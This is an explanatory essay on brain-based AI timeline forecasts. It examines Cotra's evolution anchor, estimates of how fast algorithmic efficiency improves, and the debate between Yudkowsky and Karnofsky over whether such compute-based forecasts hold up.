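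Cotra's overall median was in the early 2050s, later than 2045 partly because she placed a tenth of her probability beyond all the anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the full result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Karnofsky gives more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. He notes that Cotra expected the model to be too aggressive for the first few years and too conservative for dates more than 50 years away. By 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* described a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible.

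### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor assumes that developers have to repeat the whole process that produced human intelligence. It adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that lived between the first neurons and modern humans:

total FLOP = length of time × FLOP/s of all the animals alive at once

Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, when animals split from other forms of life, because nearly all animals have neurons. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

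Cotra estimated the number of FLOP/s from nematodes, a group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at any time. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she assumed 10,000 FLOP/s per worm. A population of 10^21 would then perform 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

Nematodes dominate the total because there are so many of them and they have existed for so long. Today's seven billion or so humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But the human population was tiny until recently. Even if seven billion people had been alive for the last 10,000 years, their brains would have done only about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, less than 1/40,000 of the total. The evolution anchor therefore depends on a rough count of worms and an equally rough guess at the FLOP/s of each worm's nervous system, and hardly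 at all on the estimate for the human brain.

Cotra used a median of 10^41 FLOP, with a longer tail below it than above. She pointed out that developers should be able to do better than evolution. AlphaStar's training used about 10^23 FLOP, equal to a hundredth of a second of evolution at 10^25 FLOP/s. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She still kept that median, partly to compensate for what her total might have missed, such as the chemistry inside the cells of animals with very few neurons.

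Karnofsky considers the evolution anchor very conservative, because machine learning improves a model much faster than natural selection does. The anchor is mainly useful as an upper bound on the compute needed. Evolution did produce human intelligence, so anyone with enough compute to repeat the process would have at least one way to produce it.

### Objections to the evolution anchor

Nuño Sempere objected in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* that Cotra's total includes the animals' brains but not their environment. Animals became better at finding food and avoiding predators because their environment contained both, so a computer repeating evolution would have to simulate it as well.

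How much computation the simulated environment adds depends on the detail required. One reply to Sempere suggested leaving out the worms and giving each of ten billion human-sized creatures its own graphics card, running at 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is enough to render a nearly photorealistic world. Together the cards would run at 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, raising the anchor by only half. The same reply suggested that better design might cut the computation needed for the simulation by a factor of a million. But if each of the 10^21 worms needed such a card, the total computation would rise to 5 × 10^51 FLOP.

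*Revisiting the evolution anchor* collects criticisms of this kind and their effects. Ege Erdil used thermodynamics to estimate that simulating the whole Earth would take 10^45 FLOP. A simulation that follows every molecule would take about 10^60. That much detail seems unnecessary, because most molecules make no difference to which animals survive, and programs have learned to play games and control robots in very simple virtual worlds. Still, nobody has shown that a simple world could produce human-level intelligence.

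Cotra assumed that the compute required for this anchor would halve every two years as algorithms improved. If methods for simulating environments improve more slowly than methods for training networks, the total compute required will fall more slowly.

Another objection is that evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and for most species a bigger brain isn't worth the energy it takes. This makes evolution a poor guide to how much compute a deliberate search would need, but it mostly suggests the anchor is too high. Developers could select directly for the abilities they want. They could also use much smaller populations, since the number of worms in the soil depends on the food supply, not on how many a search needs. A designed test could also measure ability more cleanly than survival does, since survival often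 depends on luck. Marius Hobbhahn, who thought evolutionary methods inefficient, cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

The objection is stronger if intelligence was a lucky by-product, because repeating evolution might then fail to produce it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this possibility in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Only intelligent beings can ask how they evolved, so they will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Its evolution on Earth is therefore little evidence of how often intelligence evolves.

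Suppose that evolution on a planet like Earth has a probability p of producing human-level intelligence. Someone who had to keep repeating the process until it worked would need 1/p attempts on average:

expected FLOP = 10^41 / p

If p is one in a million, the expected total is 10^47 FLOP. Erdil also estimates the effect at up to six orders of magnitude, but nobody has a good way to measure p.

Shulman and Bostrom's best reply draws on other animals. Humans could not discuss the matter unless their own ancestors had become intelligent, but they could do so even if crows and octopuses had not. Both became good at solving problems in lineages that split from the human lineage hundreds of millions of years ago. This suggests that evolution can reach their level without extraordinary luck. The evidence is weaker for the remaining steps to language and science, which only the human lineage has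 taken.

The size of the correction also depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. On one view, your existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers. Such theories make the evolution of intelligence more likely, so this view implies a smaller correction.

These objections would change Cotra's dates only modestly. If output grew by 3% a year, 1% of the American economy would be about $2 trillion by 2100. At the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar, that would buy 2 × 10^36 FLOP. A hundred-thousandfold gain from better algorithms would make this equivalent to 2 × 10^41 FLOP with 2020 methods, just above the evolution anchor's median, so about half of the anchor's 10% weight becomes affordable by the end of the century. If repeating evolution actually took a million times more computation, nearly all of that half could be lost, and the chance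 of transformative AI by 2100 would fall from about 80% to about 75%. The median date would change less, because most of the anchor's weight becomes affordable only after the middle of the century.

The objections weaken the upper bound more. Cotra was about 90% confident that 2020 methods would work with the evolution anchor's compute or less, though she considered 75% defensible. If repeating evolution takes 10^47 FLOP or more, then on her assumptions nobody will be able to afford it this century. Her confidence would then have to depend on the evidence that training is far more efficient than natural selection.

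## How algorithmic efficiency changes the compute required

Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to match the brain, which may be more than the minimum needed. The amount an AI needs depends on its algorithms and falls as people improve them. For example, someone who carefully measured a machine that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time would still conclude that the job takes about a million operations, but a program that uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 does it in three.

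Any figure for training compute needs to specify the year it applies to, because better algorithms reduce the compute required. If they cut the requirement to a third every year, a little over four years of progress would offset a hundredfold underestimate of the brain's compute.

### Effective compute

Forecasters combine more computing power and better algorithms in a single quantity:

effective compute = physical training compute × gain in efficiency since a base year

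Suppose a model that would have taken 10^27 FLOP to train with 2020 methods now takes 10^25 FLOP. Training has become a hundred times more efficient, so a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^28 FLOP of effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year and spending by a factor of 2.5, so physical compute grows about fourfold. Better algorithms bring the growth in effective compute to about tenfold a year, which the paper considers conservative.

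A made-up example shows how much the last factor matters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's long-horizon anchor has a median of 10^38. A forecaster who accepted that anchor, and ignored any gains since 2020, would have twelve orders of magnitude to cover. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve by a factor of a, the wait is:

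years = 12 / (log₁₀ 3.6 + log₁₀ a)

This gives about 18 years if algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, close to the rate Cotra assumed. It gives about 12 years if they improve threefold a year and about 8 years if they improve tenfold.

The real difference would probably be larger, because physical compute can't keep growing at this rate for 18 years. If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, spending has to grow 2.4-fold a year. A run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $1 trillion after eight years and $7 quadrillion after 18, far more than the world economy produces in a year. Spending would level off long before reaching that amount, which would delay the date further.

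### Measuring the gain

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They look at how much more capable models have become, work out how much of that the extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that they can't explain by counting workers and machines. The part attributed to algorithms includes everything that improved apart from compute, such as the training data.

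Researchers commonly measure gains in algorithmic efficiency in two ways. One is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different times, and fit a trend line to the compute they used. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to both compute and date. Both methods need an estimate of each model's training compute, which companies often keep secret, and a test that stays useful for years, which few tests do.

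*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* describes a 2013 survey of older programs, in which Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. She considered this estimate optimistic because people tend to study problems where progress has been fast.

The standard figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 systems from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance in pretraining (the main training phase, in which a model learns to predict text) halved every 8.4 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three. The 95% confidence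 interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of roughly 1.8 to 6.3 a year. A later calculation with newer data widened the interval to a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the problem that tests become too easy. They put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the tests, the researchers could estimate all the values together and compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. They then used this scale to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls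 by a factor of six each year. That factor ranges from 2 to 50 depending on which family of models they used to estimate how much capability extra compute adds. For that step, the main analysis used only a dozen models, all from Meta's Llama series.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper fits a trend line to the compute needed to reach each of several levels of performance. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to some levels fell about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher expected a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

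Trend lines fitted to so few points can be very unstable. One of Scher's implied that the compute required fell by a factor of 30,000 a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the compute. If the compute required fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of about 240 million in a year. Algorithms didn't improve that fast. More likely, one company used its compute less efficiently than the other.

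Scher's figure also describes catching up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up is easier than reaching a capability first, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one (the "teacher"), a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A brain-based forecast is about the first system to reach a human level, which would have no teacher at that level, so a catch-up rate is probably too fast for this purpose.

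Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, show that the estimated reduction in compute depends heavily on what is counted. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Improvements shared by the whole field reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of this period, or about 3.5-fold a year. But the compute used for the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, or close to 8,000-fold with small developers included. Two models from the same company could differ 40-fold in efficiency.

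Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the leading models' performance to scale. The best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start. Their data end in March 2025, so they largely exclude the later growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the estimates, including his own, and guessed that algorithmic efficiency was really growing about tenfold a year across all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He said his guess might change from day to day. He also accepted Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 paper had wrongly assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time. If the companies with the most compute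 also had the best methods, for example, a statistical model could easily attribute the effects of one to the other. Ho called this problem potentially devastating, because the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

### What the Transformer contributed

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a model trained in late 2024 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, even though the two are built in much the same way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for improvements that could add up to the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 paper from 2012 to 2023.

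Researchers began with a small, modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the network needed to predict text equally well. Most changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate increases, including the one from replacing the Transformer with an older design, gave a factor of 21.7. When the researchers made all the changes together, the compute needed rose by a factor of only 7.9, so some of the improvements overlapped. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time raised the total efficiency gain to a factor of about 76.

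That left a gap of nearly 300-fold. To explain it, they tested whether some improvements matter more in larger training runs. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. They measured each network's loss, which is lower when it predicts text better. No network can get below a certain loss, because text is partly unpredictable, and they put this floor at 1.9. With C as the training compute, the results fitted these curves:

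LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

The larger exponent means the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. For the LSTM to match the Transformer's loss, its compute has to grow in proportion to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore more than doubles the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

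The benefit of a second improvement also grows with scale. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make the network larger. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that network size and the amount of text should grow together, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give similar results for small training runs but different results for large ones.

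At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate an efficiency gain of 352-fold from the switch to Transformers, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla scaling and 2.6-fold from everything else they counted. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the decade might have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

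The large figure depends on a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers had to extend their curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP. Better training settings for large LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since nobody has spent years learning to train them as people have with Transformers. The experiments are stronger evidence that the gain grows with scale than for any particular total.

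If the gain does grow with scale, the yearly rate becomes hard to interpret because it depends on the baseline. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers once and then only built bigger Transformers. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM would keep rising, by about 63% a year on Gundlach and colleagues' figures, even without any new algorithms, but it wouldn't rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

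Cotra's brain-based training estimates use the methods of 2020, when Transformers were already standard. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. A forecaster who adjusts Cotra's estimates using a rate of progress measured from 2012 may therefore count that gain twice.

It also undermines the practice of calculating effective compute by simply multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a sudden improvement in algorithms would bring little benefit until training compute increased. If spending on compute stalled, measured progress in algorithms would soon stall too.

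### Core algorithms and data

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes the Transformer itself and the correction to how developers scaled it. He attributes up to a threefold improvement to networks that use only some of their parameters at a time, less than 1.5-fold to five smaller changes, and another twofold to changes that Gundlach and colleagues didn't cover.

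Byrnes thinks the higher rates combine different kinds of improvement. Some of the work makes programs run faster on particular chips, and those gains are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. Forecasters can also count them twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and finds that the share drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for data from each other. Its engineers then get the share back to 60%. The company may call this a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms, but a forecast that assumes the new chips run at 60% already includes that gain. Byrnes suspects this double counting explains part of the estimate of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

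Byrnes is equally doubtful about the apparent agreement between the rates at which training and running costs fall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the cost of running models by 3.2-fold a year, close to the rate for training, and pools the two. Byrnes thinks running costs have fallen, but mostly because better and better large models are distilled into small ones, which would make the similarity between the two rates a coincidence.

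To check his account, Byrnes compared GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a program that can train a model to match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. He suggests that the 600-fold difference could break down into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better data. He chose these factors to fit the total and didn't measure them, so they show only that his account is possible.

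Beren Millidge argues more strongly for the role of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). The Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its training data. That data contained huge amounts of mathematics, code and questions like those used to test the models. Millidge argues from experience, but suggests that training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute could settle the question.

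Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han did much the same in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections with up to 10^19 FLOP. On a set of fairly easy questions, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

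Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the two gains were fully independent, they would multiply to 44-fold. The reason for the gap is unclear, because the test scores showed little interaction between recipes and data. Noise in the tests may explain part of it.

The experiment probably understates what recipes contributed, since many improvements were meant to stop large runs from failing, and its largest run was less than a millionth the size of the biggest commercial ones. It may overstate the value of careful filtering, which small networks need more than large ones. It also left out data written by experts or generated by other models, which companies now spend billions on. It is still the most direct evidence on Millidge's claim, which it supports for small models.

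Better data matters less for a brain-based forecast than better learning algorithms. It reduces the compute needed for the tasks it covers, but producing it takes work that a FLOP count leaves out. Examples of office work may make a model much better at office work without reducing the compute needed for a system that can learn an unfamiliar job as a person does.

### How the rates change a date

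The table applies the published rates to the earlier example, with twelve orders of magnitude to cover and physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to cover the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithms since 2018 | at most 1.3 times | 18 |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 16 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 14 |
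| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 12 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared improvements, 2022–2025 | 3.5 times | 11 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 9 |
| Anson Ho's guess, 2026 | All training | 10 times | 8 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 5 to 7 |

The rows measure different things, so the middle of the table isn't a good estimate of the true rate. The low figures leave out a lot, such as post-training in the first four rows. The high ones include distillation and training aimed at the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which would mean 9 to 14 years in this example. Anson Ho's wider interval of 2 to 50 times a year would mean 5 to 14 years.

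The example also assumes that the rate stays constant and applies equally to every task. Both assumptions become less safe as the forecast gets longer. Over five years, a rate of 60 would multiply efficiency by nearly a billion, and nobody knows whether improvements of that size are possible. The main reason to think large improvements remain comes from comparing how people and machines learn.

### Learning from less data

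In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 200 million words by the age of 18. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which is 50,000 to a million times as much. Driving shows a similar gap. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even if the teenager's previous 16 years of seeing and moving count as training.

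The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because a language model learns many languages and the contents of whole libraries, which no child does. But models also need a lot of data for each new skill. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples for a single kind of task, and a model may attempt each exercise hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do it once or twice.

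Larger networks learn more from each word, and the brain, with at least 10^14 synapses, may be larger than any current model. This explains only a small part of the gap. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a network with N parameters trained on D tokens has a loss of:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. When a developer splits compute optimally between parameters and data, the second term is about 82% as large as the third. An infinitely large network would have no second term, so the third could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The amount of data could then fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. If people learn thousands of times more efficiently than this, they must be doing something that the formula doesn't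 describe.

The usual reply is that evolution did much of the child's training in advance. Patel answers that the genome is too small to contain a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, and Cotra's more compact figure is 0.75 gigabytes. Leading models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings and goals for learning, with most of the learning still happening in each person's lifetime. He adds that evolution can't explain why an educated adult picks up a new programming language so easily when a model already trained on most of the internet still needs masses of examples.

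The genome's size limits how much information evolution could store in it, but not how much search it took to find that information. A learning rule short enough to fit on a page could still have taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Patel's argument therefore gives much more reason to think that a compact, efficient learning algorithm exists than that people will find it soon.

Another reply is that children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including the senses would raise a child's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the gap to roughly a thousandfold. He doubts that this data matters much to general intelligence, because people born blind or deaf still have general intelligence. A reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that people can look for the information they are missing and get feedback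 on what they do, whereas a model in pretraining mostly has to learn from text that somebody else chose.

### Less data may not mean less compute

A method that needs little data may still need a lot of computation, which is what brain-based forecasts estimate. A child who hears 2,000 words an hour hears one every 1.8 seconds. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the child's brain does 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP in that time. Training a network takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure for the largest current models, takes about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per token. The brain would do about 60 times as much computation per word as the model does per token, though much of the brain's computation has nothing to do with the word.

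By adulthood, the brain's waking computation totals about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1/250 of the largest training runs. The child's advantage is therefore much smaller in computation than in data, and far less certain. It nearly disappears if the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, and is at least 25,000-fold if the brain does 10^13.

Byrnes thinks a new kind of AI that doesn't depend on training data for its abilities will eventually replace language models, and he expects the right algorithm for it to need very little compute. An efficient version could go from a random starting point to AGI with so little compute that researchers could quickly test and improve it. He sees the history of language models as weak support for part of this view. If their core algorithms became only ten times more efficient in eight years, researchers may get close to the best version of a method soon after they start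 using it, and a new method might also reach its full strength quickly.

If Byrnes is right, effective compute would jump when somebody found the algorithm, and nobody could predict when from past rates of improvement or chip prices. But no existing system shows that such an algorithm would need little compute to run. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects that whatever is missing for human-like learning will need more compute, but concedes that this may be a failure of imagination.

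## Objections to brain-based forecasts and how they have fared

If somebody finds a way to build AI with much less computation, an estimate of the brain's computation may be little help in predicting when AI will arrive. This was one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objections to Cotra's report. Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue between himself and imagined versions of Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy. He thought better numbers would not fix the report, because it was a mistake to start from the brain's computation.

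### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have good charts of computing power, but they can hardly measure the knowledge and know almost nothing about how it changes the computing power required. Yudkowsky holds that ignorance of any one of the three is enough to make a forecast of the date unreliable. A forecaster can learn from the brain only how much computation evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's.

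Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. The comparison looks absurd because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks comparing their computation would look just as absurd to someone who knew how each uses it.

Yudkowsky expects brain-based estimates to be too high because of two differences between neurons and computer hardware. First, neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can fit only about 100 sequential steps into a quick act of perception, and it compensates by using huge numbers of neurons at once. A fast processor can do a thousand parallel operations in sequence, but a thousand slow parts generally can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last. Second, neurons are noisy,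 and exact circuits can imitate noisy ones with less computation than noisy circuits need to imitate exact ones. He concludes that a skilled builder could make a human-level mind with fewer FLOP/s than the brain usefully performs.

The energy comparison is less damaging than it seems, because two chips can run the same program with the same number of operations while using very different amounts of energy. Operation counts therefore carry over between machines better than power use does, but only if the programs are alike. Cotra had little evidence that a trained network resembles a brain in this respect. She looked at whether evolution or engineers had produced the more efficient designs in other fields, and compared AI systems with animals of similar computing power. For instance, DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much compute as a honeybee's brain and seemed to her about equally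 impressive. Astral Codex Ten questioned which abilities this comparison was meant to judge.

Yudkowsky also points to the record of earlier forecasts. In 1988 Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations a second by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive with them. Around 2006, someone on the internet tried to fix the method by counting the operations evolution had used, and got about 10^43. Yudkowsky sees Cotra's switch to training compute as another repair of the same kind. He also cites the writer Charles Platt's rule that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, which matches the date of about 2050 in Cotra's 2020 report.

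A few failed forecasts are weak evidence against a different method. Moravec left out the compute needed to produce the software by training, which is most of what Cotra's model estimates. Yudkowsky's own early forecast was no better, as he acknowledges. In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off.

His suspicion about the thirty years does have some support. Cotra's starting estimates of training compute spanned 17 orders of magnitude, yet four of her six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. Astral Codex Ten notes that the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052 at the time, and that 352 AI experts in an earlier survey had given 2062. These forecasts may be close together because they are roughly right, or because people adjusted uncertain inputs until the answer looked reasonable.

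Yudkowsky's last objection was that researchers would find new methods that use computation differently. Cotra's model already allowed for better algorithms, but he didn't think a steady rate of improvement could describe what would happen. He expected researchers in 2040 to be doing something other than a faster version of the training she described, with trillions of rounds on a network of 300 trillion parameters.

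He tested whether the rate is steady by applying Cotra's rate to the past. If the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should match any AI result of 2021 with about 50 times the compute, and a network designed before the Transformer should match GPT-2 with about twice the compute. He found both hard to believe.

Later evidence supports part of this. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, at the scale of 2023, switching from LSTMs to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350, which makes Cotra's rate look too slow. But they could still express the change as a multiple of compute, although the multiple depended on scale. Yudkowsky's example of a possible new method was "mixture of experts", in which a network uses only some of its parts for each input, though he doubted it would lead anywhere. Developers did adopt it, and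 Byrnes credits it with at most a threefold saving, which is useful but far too small to make the old calculation irrelevant.

If deep learning leads to AGI quickly, Cotra's date is too late. If it would take until the 2050s, researchers have three decades to find a method that needs less compute, so her date is probably still too late. This argument doesn't depend on any particular invention, and it is a good reason to move the median earlier. It doesn't rule out a late date, because deep learning could stall without anybody finding a replacement.

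### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, accepted many of the criticisms and still thought the report useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that Cotra's model treats AI as the product of one enormous training run and compute as the only serious obstacle. He expects both assumptions to be wrong. He thinks it more likely that narrow systems will spread through the economy, attracting money and producing data, until some combination of them can automate enough research to transform the world.

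Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's report with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's model leaves out things that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of finding training data for some tasks. Karnofsky therefore uses it to set limits on what a reasonable person could believe.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
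| --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33–90% |

The later limits are based on computation becoming abundant. On Cotra's figures, by 2060 somebody could afford arguably the biggest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and researchers would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. By 2100 somebody could afford as much computation as all the animals in history have done. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He normally uses that phrase to mean a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowered his estimate to 50% because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof.

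Treating the compute estimate as an upper bound answers the complaint that nobody will build AI the way Cotra describes, since a method that needs less compute would only bring the date forward. But this is hard to reconcile with her median. The date when there will be enough compute for even a wasteful method should fall towards the late end of the forecast, with most of the probability before it. Yudkowsky had already objected that Open Philanthropy treated a predictable overestimate as though it were equally likely to be too high or too low.

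Karnofsky's limit on early dates looks weaker than his limits on late ones. He had little sympathy for anyone who gave more than a 50% chance by 2036, and many forecasters now do. But he also wrote that the report slightly understated the case for 2036, because profitable AI could attract investment, which would improve chips and algorithms and so make AI more profitable still.

### The growth assumptions

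According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger nostalgebraist thought the forecast depended more on economics than on brains, and that the whole model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any amount of it eventually becomes affordable, including the amount evolution used.

Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast makes assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that Cotra's model is useful if its assumptions are accepted. The price of computing has also behaved roughly as she expected. Nostalgebraist's second point, made almost in passing, has held up better. He noticed that Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers, and that she said she had spent less time on that forecast than on any other major part of the model.

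An early test seemed to show that the details of Cotra's inputs hardly mattered. In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, changed several of them at once, and the median forecast moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He reweighted the anchors, cut the spending limit from 1% to 0.1% of national output and lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%. He also had the compute requirement halve every 1.5 years instead of every two to three, and the price of computing halve every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5.

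The result looks robust partly because faster algorithms brought the date forward while slower hardware and lower spending pushed it back. Changing one input at a time would have shown more clearly how much each could move the date. Marius Hobbhahn, who also reviewed Cotra's model in 2022, pointed out that the forecast was too confident because she gave each anchor a wide range of possible compute requirements but used single values for important rates of improvement. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

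### Checking the inputs

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Cotra's model and a 2023 successor with data from Epoch AI. Alexander used this comparison in a 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten.

| | Growth per year assumed | Growth per year on Epoch's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical training compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

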